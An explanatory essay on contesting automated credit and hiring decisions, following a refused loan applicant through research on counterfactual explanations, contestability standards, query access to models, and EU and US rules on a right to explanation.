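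Someone who cares only about better decisions could welcome such a result, just as they could welcome the random highlighting that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. The result would justify reminding people about bias, but not believing what the charts show. In a real system, the charts' content would matter. If Ana's bank used random charts, half would show low bias, and an officer who believed one of those would have less reason to question the postcode penalty.

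## Can a biased or incomplete explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The bank turned Ana down with one sentence of explanation, and she thinks it made a mistake. She needs information that gives the bank a reason to look at her case again, but she doesn't need a complete account of her score.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as the provision of such information. A person can contest a decision if she has information to use as a basis for demanding its revocation, which they take to include a review, a correction or a new run of the procedure. They separate this from two other purposes that an explanation can have:

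| | Justification | Recourse | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it concerns | Using the model at all | A future decision | A past decision |
| Who has the work | The institution, which must defend the model | The applicant, who must change something | The applicant, who must find an error |
| Example for Ana | "Our tests show that the scores predict repayment" | "Earn 8,000 euros more and apply again" | "We have your income as 24,000 euros" |

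Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual can't be expected to serve both recourse and contesting a decision. An applicant who asks for recourse accepts the refusal and wants to do better next time, so she and the bank can cooperate. If she thinks the refusal was wrong, the bank may prefer that she never finds out why, because it can lose money or trust over an error. Useful advice on recourse also concerns things people can change, such as savings, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as age or race.

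*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) uses "contestability" more broadly than Huang and Grote, counting recourse as part of it, while they treat the two as separate. Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that someone should review the decision, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. Their definition of contestability requires only the triggering standard.

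### Challenging a decision without an explanation

Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, tentatively suggests that contestability can partly replace transparency. People may be able to challenge a system's outputs even when nobody can explain how it works inside, because they needn't know exactly how a decision was made to object that it is wrong or unfair. He describes three forms this could take. A person could review each output and treat it as one piece of evidence among others. Developers could ask people about a system's accuracy and fairness while building it. Challenges could also be fed back into the model as error signals, much as a music service adjusts its suggestions when a listener dislikes a song.

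Walmsley sees problems with human review and with error signals. Reviewers have their own biases and take time. A defendant who calls his risk score too high has different interests from a listener who dislikes a song. Such feedback would also improve later decisions more than the one in dispute.

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, but they think this right requires explanations. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that Kaminski and Urban call contestation without an explanation a "meaningless endeavor". A litigant who doesn't know how a system profiled her can't say whether it relied on correct and reasonable grounds.

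Which side is right depends on what the person already knows. If a school's software flags a student for cheating, she knows whether she cheated, and she can produce her drafts without learning anything about the software. Ana can tell the bank that she is a good risk, but so do the other applicants it refuses. Without an explanation, she wouldn't know whether to dispute her income, her debts or something else in the file.

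In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that even a good explanation is not enough, because people also need evidence to test it. He reviewed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11. Among those with access, the success rate was 94% whether they received a detailed explanation or none. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no access lost.

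These figures can't show that access helps plaintiffs win. As Stewart says, lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and plaintiffs with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. He also coded every case himself and counted borderline cases as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system. Plaintiffs who can make such claims already have a better case, so the categories partly create the link between access and winning.

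His examples are more informative than the percentages. A US agency won a settlement from the company iTutorGroup because the agency could compare many applicants and see that the hiring software filtered out those over 55. No explanation of a single rejection would have revealed that pattern. By contrast, a defendant named Loomis couldn't check how COMPAS had weighed his details, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in his sentencing.

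### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a bank reverse a decision by the bank's own standards. They begin by separating three decisions about the same person, where 1 means lending and 0 means refusing:

- The normatively correct decision is d\* = y, where y is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. A bank with perfect foresight would always make it.
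- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for the person's true details, p(x) for the true probability that someone with those details repays, and τ for the bank's threshold.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ stands for the details on file and p̂ for the model's estimate.

In this framework, a decision is "normatively correct" if it fits the bank's aim of lending to people who will repay, whether or not it is morally right.

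The actual decision was to refuse Ana a loan, because the details on file gave 0.46. If the model's estimates are accurate, the epistemically correct decision was to lend, because her true details give 0.51. The normatively correct decision is unknown, because nobody knows whether she would repay. A refusal can therefore be wrong because of an error in the file or the model, and it can turn out badly even when both are right. Freiesleben and colleagues mention an applicant whose whole record suggests they won't repay but who later wins the lottery and repays.

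They then define four levels of contestability, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't fit what the person would in fact do | New evidence that overrules the old |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't fit what her true details warrant | Wrong details on file; equally good models that disagree |
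| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about someone with similar details | A counterfactual or Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for someone with similar details | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Only normative and epistemic contestability give grounds for reversing the decision. Almost every model makes some mistakes, so a mistake about a similar person does not show whether the decision about this person was right.

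### Why a strange explanation proves so little

People often judge explanations by rules of thumb. With loans, they expect similar applicants to get the same decision, a higher income never to hurt an application, and certain facts to be enough to justify approval or refusal. An explanation that conflicts with one of these rules looks to them like proof of a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a striking conflict in a model they trained on German credit data. It refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Asking for 38 more shouldn't turn a refusal into a loan. If both requests deserve the same answer, the model gets one of them wrong, but the applicant can't tell which. Perhaps the bank should have refused both. (The researchers let this model overfit on purpose. It was right for 68% of test cases, and approving everybody would have been right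 for about 70%.)

They prove that this limit is general, and that it remains even when the intuition is sound. Their counterexamples use a toy model with one input, x, between 0 and 1. The true probability of repayment equals x, so a bank with a threshold of 0.5 should lend from 0.5 upwards. The model instead estimates 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it lends to people between 0.25 and 0.75. The cases below follow theirs:

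| Explanation | Person | What looks wrong | Actual error nearby | Decision about this person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | x = 0.20, refused | Someone at 0.26 gets the loan | The person at 0.26 shouldn't get it | Correct |
| LIME | x = 0.60, approved | A higher x lowers the score | At 0.55, the model estimates 0.90 | Correct |
| Anchor | x = 0.55, approved | The rule also covers people below 0.5, who should be refused | The person at 0.49 shouldn't get the loan | Correct |

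The LIME explanation in this example matches the model perfectly, so greater faithfulness wouldn't help. LIME also supports the weakest conclusion of the three, because an estimate can be far off and still fall on the correct side of the threshold. At 0.60, every decision within a distance of 0.1 is correct, even though the model reverses the direction of the relationship.

The proofs cover explanations combined with general rules of thumb, but people also know particular facts about themselves. Suppose the bank tells Ana that she would have received the loan with a recorded income of 32,000 euros. This doesn't conflict with any rule of thumb, but it implies that the bank recorded a lower income, and her payslips show that she earns 34,000. She now has strong grounds for a challenge, although the proof comes from her payslips and the counterfactual only prompted her to check them.

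A conflict with a rule of thumb may also be enough to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues accept it as a possible starting point, and an applicant who discovers that she would have got the loan if she had asked for 38 more has surely shown a serious possibility of error. Their result therefore implies that these explanations can't justify reversing a decision, but they still have some use under Huang and Grote's lower standard.

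### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. The simplest is a wrong detail on file. If a person proves that her true details are x, not the recorded x̃, and the model decides differently on x, she has shown that the decision was epistemically wrong. This assumes that the model is right, but the bank can hardly object to that, because it relies on the model. To use this evidence, people need to see the details on file and find out what the model would decide with the corrected ones.

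Another kind is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices produce models that perform about equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose Ana's bank repeats its training 100 times with different choices, and 30 of the models would give her the loan. If lending is correct, 70 of the models are wrong about her, and if refusing is correct, 30 are. Either way, a model chosen at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares.

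That figure describes the bank's way of choosing a model, not the chance that Ana's own refusal was wrong. If she should have been refused, the decision was correct however many other models would have approved her. The figure would also be 30% if 70 models approved her and 30 refused, but her case would be much stronger, because the bank would be relying on a minority verdict with no reason to prefer it. Ana should therefore ask what share of the models would approve her. If only 30% would, that may justify a review but is weak grounds for reversing the decision.

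The last kind is overruling evidence, which consists of relevant facts that the model didn't use. The student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes or the version history of her essay. Ana might show that for ten years she has paid a rent higher than the loan instalments. She could accept the bank's assessment of the details it had and still argue that they left out something important. But the model has no input for rent, so she would have to persuade a person that her payments raise her chance of repaying enough to change the decision.

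In support, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the predictions are the best possible. This holds for a threshold of 0.50, which Ana's bank uses, but not for every threshold. Suppose a cautious bank lends only above 0.80, and 89 of 100 similar applicants would repay. It lends to all of them and makes 11 mistakes. New evidence then divides the applicants into two groups of 50. Everyone in the first group would repay, but only 39 people in the second would. The bank now refuses the second group, since 39 in 50 is only 78%, and makes 39 mistakes. If a default costs it four times as much as a missed loan, its losses still fall from 44 units to 39. More evidence helps the bank by its own standards, but it can also lead the bank to turn away more people who would have repaid.

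### Ana's challenge

The sentence "The applicant's income is too low" contains no figure, but it identifies the entry Ana should check. She asks what income the bank has on file, learns that it is 24,000 euros, and sends payslips showing 34,000. The bank runs the model again, the score rises to 0.51, and she gets the loan. So an incomplete explanation can be enough to start a successful challenge. It could also have prevented the challenge, because an applicant who considers 34,000 euros a modest income might accept the explanation and never ask for the figure.

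Ana wins her challenge without learning that the model penalises her postcode. She argues that the bank's own model would approve her loan if it were given the right income. The model still subtracts 0.06 for her address, and her challenge gives the bank no reason to examine that penalty.

The outcome changes if her true income is lower. In each row below, the bank has 24,000 euros on file.

| Ana's true income | Score with the income correct | Result | Score if the postcode penalty also goes |
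|---|---|---|---|
| 34,000 euros | 0.51 | Granted | 0.57 |
| 31,000 euros | 0.495 | Refused | 0.555 |
| 24,000 euros | 0.46 | Refused | 0.52 |

If Ana earns 31,000 euros, she finds a real mistake but her challenge still fails, because correcting the mistake doesn't raise her score to 0.50. The bank can truthfully say that the mistake made no difference to the result.

If she earns 24,000 euros, the record is right. She checks it, finds nothing to dispute and has no reason to look further, although she would have received the loan without the postcode penalty. The one-sentence explanation is then worse than no explanation, because it directs her to a correct entry and gives her the impression that she has checked the grounds for her refusal. The record of her rent might still get her the loan, but only as new evidence about her, not as a challenge to the penalty.

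Even if she learned about the penalty, she might not have a case under the framework of Freiesleben and colleagues. If people in her area do default more often than people elsewhere with the same details, the penalty makes the model's estimate more accurate, and the refusal is epistemically correct. The bank has failed by its own standards only if the penalty is a quirk of the training data. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave moral objections aside, though they accept that people can also contest decisions on those grounds. They also assume that the bank and the applicant both want a correct prediction, and say that this is not true in many real disputes.

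Huang and Grote's account allows for Ana's moral objection. On their account, a counterfactual can support a challenge if it changes something that moral, institutional or legal standards don't allow the decision to depend on, and if the result is robust enough to warrant review. It needn't be the smallest change that would have led to approval. In their example, an employer rejects Kenji but would have hired him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. He can challenge the rejection on the basis of race even if the software selects the explanation about experience. Likewise, Ana could object to the postcode penalty even though income contributed more to her score, but she would first have to learn that the penalty exists.

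### What counterfactual explanations miss

Huang and Grote examine three ways a decision can go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would help the person affected find out. In discrimination cases, the right counterfactual can be powerful evidence, but an organisation that cherry-picks its explanations can withhold it. Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. An employer's model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of changes takes three tests for two yes-or-no characteristics, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten.

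The same counterfactual can also help one person and not another. Employers rejected Kyle Behm after personality tests. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview would not have been enough to show that a rejection was wrong. He also had to show that his bipolar disorder had affected the result and that the disorder didn't matter for the job. His good reports from earlier jobs could have helped him show this, but another applicant with the same condition might not have such reports.

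A model can also rely on a pattern that is generally sound but doesn't apply to a particular person. Huang and Grote's example is Yaojun, a vegan, for whom a hospital's model predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue. According to the counterfactual explanation, the prediction would change if he weren't vegan. This seems reasonable, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual gives him grounds for a challenge only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't fit him.

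The third problem is wrong records. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income, perhaps through a clerical error or an outdated entry. A counterfactual would expose the mistake only if it concerned that ratio and gave a number she could compare with her own. Huang and Grote recommend a much simpler check: showing applicants their records and asking them to confirm the details. That would have caught the error in Ana's income before any explanation was needed.

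### Letting people query the model

For the other failures, Huang and Grote propose that people choose the counterfactuals themselves. A refused applicant could change details in her own case and see what the model does, up to a fixed number of times. The organisation then couldn't decide which counterfactuals she sees, and she could use things only she knows about her life.

Stewart works out a similar proposal in more detail. People would have 30 days after an adverse decision to ask for access, and could then submit up to 50 altered versions of their case to the same version of the model. They would see the scores but not the model's internal workings. They would have grounds for an appeal if a change that ought not to matter took the score across the threshold. In his invented example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a threshold of 0.60. When she changes her graduation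 year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to justify the difference.

Suppose Ana's income record is right and she can query the model. A query with a different postcode returns 0.52, which reveals the postcode penalty that the explanation left out. This should be enough for a review. It doesn't settle whether the bank must reverse the refusal, because the bank can still try to defend the penalty, though it would now have to do so openly.

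The bank might answer that a loan officer refused Ana and the model only advised the officer. Huang and Grote set such cases aside as too complicated and assume full automation. Stewart replies that if the score influenced the officer, the bank must explain why the score depends on the postcode, and if it didn't, it is unclear why the bank uses the score.

Ana also has to think of the postcode. Huang and Grote compare her position to that of a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows his own habits but not which of them matters. They suggest giving people summaries of the inputs a model relies on most, and access to caseworkers who know the model and earlier disputes. But caseworkers cost money, and without them the people best able to use their queries would be those who already have time, education or a lawyer in the family.

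Organisations worry that queries would reveal too much. The number of queries has to be limited because enough answers can allow someone to copy a model or infer private information from it. Stewart thinks 50 queries are too few to map a complex system, but a simple one is much easier to copy. If a score is a weighted sum of 20 numbers, 21 well-chosen queries reveal every weight, and refused applicants could pool their answers. A bank with a simple model would have to accept that its formula will become known.

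People could also use what they learn to game the system. Walmsley mentions applicants who add "Oxford" or "Cambridge" to a CV in invisible white text to get past screening software. Gaming is less of a problem when the organisation can check the details people give. Knowing how income affects the decision doesn't help an applicant who has to supply payslips, but knowing about a postcode penalty might lead her to give her sister's address. Huang and Grote add that better-off people find it easier to adjust their details, so gaming could increase inequality.

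Stewart warns that a company could also cheat by making its model behave well on test queries but discriminate in real decisions, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. An applicant alone could not detect this. Stewart proposes unannounced audits and records of whether the model treats the two kinds of query differently.

Huang and Grote leave open how much burden is tolerable. Organisations could take some of it off applicants by running standard tests automatically after every refusal. Stewart estimates that 10 to 15 queries would cover the usual protected characteristics, such as race, sex and age. Postcode is not one of them, so the tests would help Ana only if whoever wrote the list had included it.

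## What the law requires of an explanation

Ana's bank is unlikely to volunteer its records or let her query its model, so what she learns depends largely on what the law requires it to tell her. Suppose she lives in the European Union, where three laws give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. Their wording is vague, and the best guide to its meaning is a dispute about a phone contract.

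### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

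In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company hadn't told CK enough for her to understand where her score came from. The company had given her a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had received equal weight. The ruling became final, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough. CK received nothing more and had to sue again.

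This time the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell CK. He said it had to disclose the data it had used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the profiling had treated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

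The Viennese court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what the GDPR requires in such a case. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and scholars had long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court held that it does, and that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Because of the word "actually", the explanation is legally required to be faithful. If the real profiling differed from what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK, the company had to explain the real profiling and account for the difference.

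The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so it isn't enough for a company to hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated. The Court based these requirements on the right to contest automated decisions, which people can't fully use unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The judgment therefore covers faithfulness, intelligibility and the ability to challenge, but not whether the reasons are morally acceptable.

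The Court suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. Ana's bank might therefore tell her only that she would have received the loan with a recorded income of 32,000 euros. But the Court also requires that the explanation let the person understand which of her data the company used, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". Neither that counterfactual nor the sentence Ana received mentions her postcode, so on the most natural reading of the judgment both fall short.

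Ana has a separate right under Article 15 to a copy of her personal data so that she can check it. This right doesn't depend on how the bank made its decision. Even if the bank's explanation is useless, she can find out that the bank recorded her income as 24,000 euros and ask it to correct the figure.

Companies can no longer refuse an explanation simply by claiming a trade secret. An Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Ana's bank could ask to keep its threshold secret, but the authority or court would decide.

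The judgment does less to help people discover a false explanation. The Viennese court had asked whether the information must allow the person to check that the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice requires the explanation to be true but doesn't require the company to provide a way to check it. A company that openly withholds information has to show it to an authority, but one that gives a plausible false explanation may never face an inspection. CK had reason to be suspicious because her good score contradicted the refusal, whereas Ana has no such clue because her explanation is consistent with her refusal.

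### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Lenders often buy credit scores from agencies, which creates a possible loophole. The agency could argue that the lender made the decision, and the lender could say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

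The Court of Justice closed most of this loophole in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) explains that the Court held a score to be an automated decision in itself if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The agency must then give the person an explanation.

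Ana's case is slightly different because her bank produces its own score. Its officer refuses anyone who scores below 0.50, so by the Court's reasoning the score is probably the decision. If the officer studied every file and often overruled the system, the GDPR's right to an explanation probably wouldn't apply, even though the postcode penalty could still have influenced the decision. A bank can therefore reduce what it has to explain by giving its staff a larger part in the decision. That might be good if the officers think for themselves, but the experiments on overreliance give reason to doubt that they always will.

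### Who gets an explanation, and what they can do with it

The three EU laws cover different people and offer different ways to challenge a decision.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is covered** | People facing a significant decision based solely on automated processing | People facing a significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, if they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | Consumers whose credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data |
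| **What the organisation must explain** | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision |
| **What challenge follows** | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a right to contest the decision | None in the Article itself | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a review of the assessment and the decision |
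| **Applies from** | May 2018 | August 2026, with complications | 20 November 2026 |

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to such automated decisions, with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the safeguards include the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own safeguards.

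The Consumer Credit Directive suits Ana best because it requires only that automated processing be involved in the assessment, so she is covered even if the officer does most of it. EU countries had to write the Directive into national law by November 2025, and SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) gives 20 November 2026 as the date the Directive's provisions apply. Courts have therefore had almost no time to interpret it. Górski expects them to look to the GDPR, because the wording is similar. If they do, the "actually applied" standard would probably extend to credit assessments that also involve people.

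The Directive also restricts the grounds for the decision, so it comes closest of the three to setting a standard for acceptable reasons. Article 18(3) requires lenders to use relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about the consumer's "income and expenses and other financial and economic circumstances". The figure of 24,000 euros plainly isn't accurate. Ana could also argue that her postcode isn't one of her financial circumstances. The bank might answer that the postcode is relevant because it helps to predict default, but the Article requires more than predictive value. Ana couldn't make this argument if the explanation left out her postcode, so the limit on acceptable reasons only helps people who receive faithful explanations.

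Article 86 of the AI Act matters more outside lending, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it therefore doesn't cover credit scoring. It could help someone like April, the job applicant whom Herbert rejected on a biased system's recommendation, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and the Article covers decisions that people make with a system's help. But the employer could exploit the Article's wording by telling April only that the system recommended excluding her and that a manager agreed. That would describe the system's role without revealing the reasons for its recommendation. The courts will have to decide whether "the main elements of the decision" include those reasons.

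The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date under *Article 113* of the amended Act. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. An employer can therefore argue that none of these systems is legally high-risk yet.

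When the postponed rules take effect, the amended Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that keeps an old hiring system unchanged might never have to give explanations under Article 86.

The GDPR may change too. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025, which were still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendments took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

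### Credit refusals in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but lenders there have had to give reasons for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, so this law, too, requires faithfulness. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her, and her right to reasons doesn't include a right to have a person review the refusal.

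The principal reasons can depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with, a choice the applicant never sees. The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to compare her with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the threshold. Ana's main factor is her income if the bank compares her with the average applicant, but it can be her postcode if the bank compares her with someone who narrowly qualified. A lender that gave only one reason could defend either as the main one. It would find it harder to justify leaving the other out, since both are large enough to have changed the result.

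In 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars on lenders that use complex algorithms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Bureau interpreted the law as barring lenders from using the excuse that a model is too complex to explain. The Bureau withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, so applicants can no longer cite them as its current position, but as of 2026 the statute still requires lenders to give specific reasons. In the EU, by contrast, the Court of Justice has rejected the excuse of complexity in a binding judgment.

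Rules outside lending vary by place. New York City requires bias audits and notice for automated hiring tools. Colorado re-enacted its AI statute in May 2026 as SB 26-189, which will require explanations of consequential decisions when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Law published an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October 2026.

In a comment on that draft, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill warns that naming a category of data gives people nothing to investigate. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" can't tell what to dispute. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can question the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it. Thornhill also wants organisations to separate the factors behind a system's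 output from their own reasons for acting on it. Ana's bank would then list the postcode separately from the officer's decision to follow the score. Colorado hasn't adopted these proposals.

### Explanations that comply with the law and help nobody

Górski argues that an organisation can formally meet its duty to explain and leave the person no better off, which he calls a "regulatory fiction". He argues that methods such as SHAP and LIME were built mainly for developers, while consumers need explanations they can act on. Giving consumers the raw output of these methods, or merely telling them that AI was involved, doesn't meet that need. He cites earlier studies in which lawyers struggled to make sense of texts with highlighted passages that had supposedly influenced a classification. Most loan applicants would probably struggle with such explanations too, though the studies didn't test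 them.

Some courts have accepted explanations of this kind. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weights its system used across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Such weights can mislead applicants. A model may give half its weight to income in general and still refuse a particular applicant mainly because of her credit history. If she saw only the general weights, she would look for a mistake in her income data instead of her credit history.

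Other writers think the whole idea of explaining models to the public is flawed. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) compares explanation software with the reasons that courts and officials give, and doubts that it can produce what lawyers would call an explanation. *An Uninterpretable Right* describes explanation rights as reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning don't match. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. Companies that turn to this literature for advice will find little they can use.

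Górski proposes reading the right to an explanation broadly, so that it includes a legal justification. The lender would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument leading from them to the decision. He argues that a bank shouldn't be able to say simply that the score decided, just as a judge who consults an expert can't simply write that the expert decided. Regulators have moved some way in this direction. Guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses ask organisations to say why they consider each category of data pertinent, and Berlin's data protection authority requires a justification for automated decisions. If the law required a legal justification, Ana's bank would have to defend its use of postcodes or stop using them.

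The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which came after the Amsterdam and Austrian rulings, rejects bare formulas and requires an explanation that helps the person contest the result. An applicant who receives a list of general weights can now argue that the company has broken the law. Freiesleben and colleagues, who showed how little standard explanations reveal about whether a decision was wrong, argue that EU law already gives people some rights to better evidence than these explanations provide. The clearest example is the right to see the data on file.

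Companies could also choose their software with the law in mind. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the AI Act's duties into three properties of explanations: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It marks each property as mandatory, desirable or unspecified for each duty and ranks explanation methods accordingly. The ranking would help a company rule out clearly unsuitable methods, but not decide which of two plausible methods is more faithful, because the common measures of faithfulness can conflict.

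Górski's justification would be useful alongside a faithful explanation, but dangerous if it replaced one. He suggests that language models could eventually write justifications from the case data and the output of explanation software, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. A bank could use such a system to write a fluent argument based on Ana's income and the terms of the loan without ever mentioning her postcode. The requirement to explain what the bank "actually applied" is her main protection against such an omission.

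The criticism is still strong when it comes to enforcement. CK won her case in Austria in October 2019, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still explaining to a court in Vienna what the company was required to give her. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

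## Reopening a decision and correcting the system after an explanation was followed

The explanation Ana received fits the refusal of her loan, so people may act on it long before anyone finds the fault. A user follows an explanation by adopting the AI system's advice because of it, as Ana's loan officer did. A decision subject follows it by accepting the outcome because of it, or by changing her life to fit it.

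Once the officer adopts the advice, the file records the decision and the reason as hers. If she writes "income too low", nobody reading the file later can tell whether she checked Ana's income or copied the system's explanation. The bank can also blame her and leave the system unchanged. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 public challenges to AI systems and found organisations using this defence. Detroit police wrongly accused a woman who was eight months pregnant after a false facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed "poor investigative work". UnitedHealth, a US health insurer, answered criticism of its algorithm by saying that the algorithm only advised the people who made the decisions. Pi and colleagues accept that such blame is sometimes fair. But disciplining one officer doesn't stop the system from giving the next one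 the same advice.

Ana's own response can be even harder to undo. Suppose the bank advises her to earn 8,000 euros more, and she spends two years getting a promotion that raises her income from 34,000 to 42,000 euros. She applies again, the bank records the new figure correctly, her score is 0.55 and she gets the loan. She already qualified on her old salary, but because the advice seems to have worked, neither she nor the bank has a reason to look at the old refusal. Reversing it wouldn't give her the two years back anyway. If she had accepted the refusal and done nothing, the time limit for a complaint might have passed.

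### Explanations and the decision to appeal

One experiment suggests that explanations make people less inclined to challenge a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, reports that researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, participants' intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of the process and 4.33 with an explanation of the outcome. All three averages are above the scale's midpoint, so participants still leaned towards appealing.

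Whether fewer appeals are welcome depends on whether the rulings were right. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and half of all losers appeal. An explanation lowers that share to 40%, equally for right and wrong rulings, and the appeal court corrects every wrong ruling it hears. The court now hears 400 appeals instead of 500. Ninety of the missing appeals would have failed anyway, so dropping them saves time and money. The other ten would have succeeded, so ten more people are left with a wrong ruling.

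A good explanation would discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against wrong ones. Researchers could test for this only by varying whether the ruling was correct, and the press release reports no such comparison. It reports that explanations raised confidence in the reliability of the process from 2.82 to 4.22. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This calls for caution because a court can make people feel respected with a false explanation.

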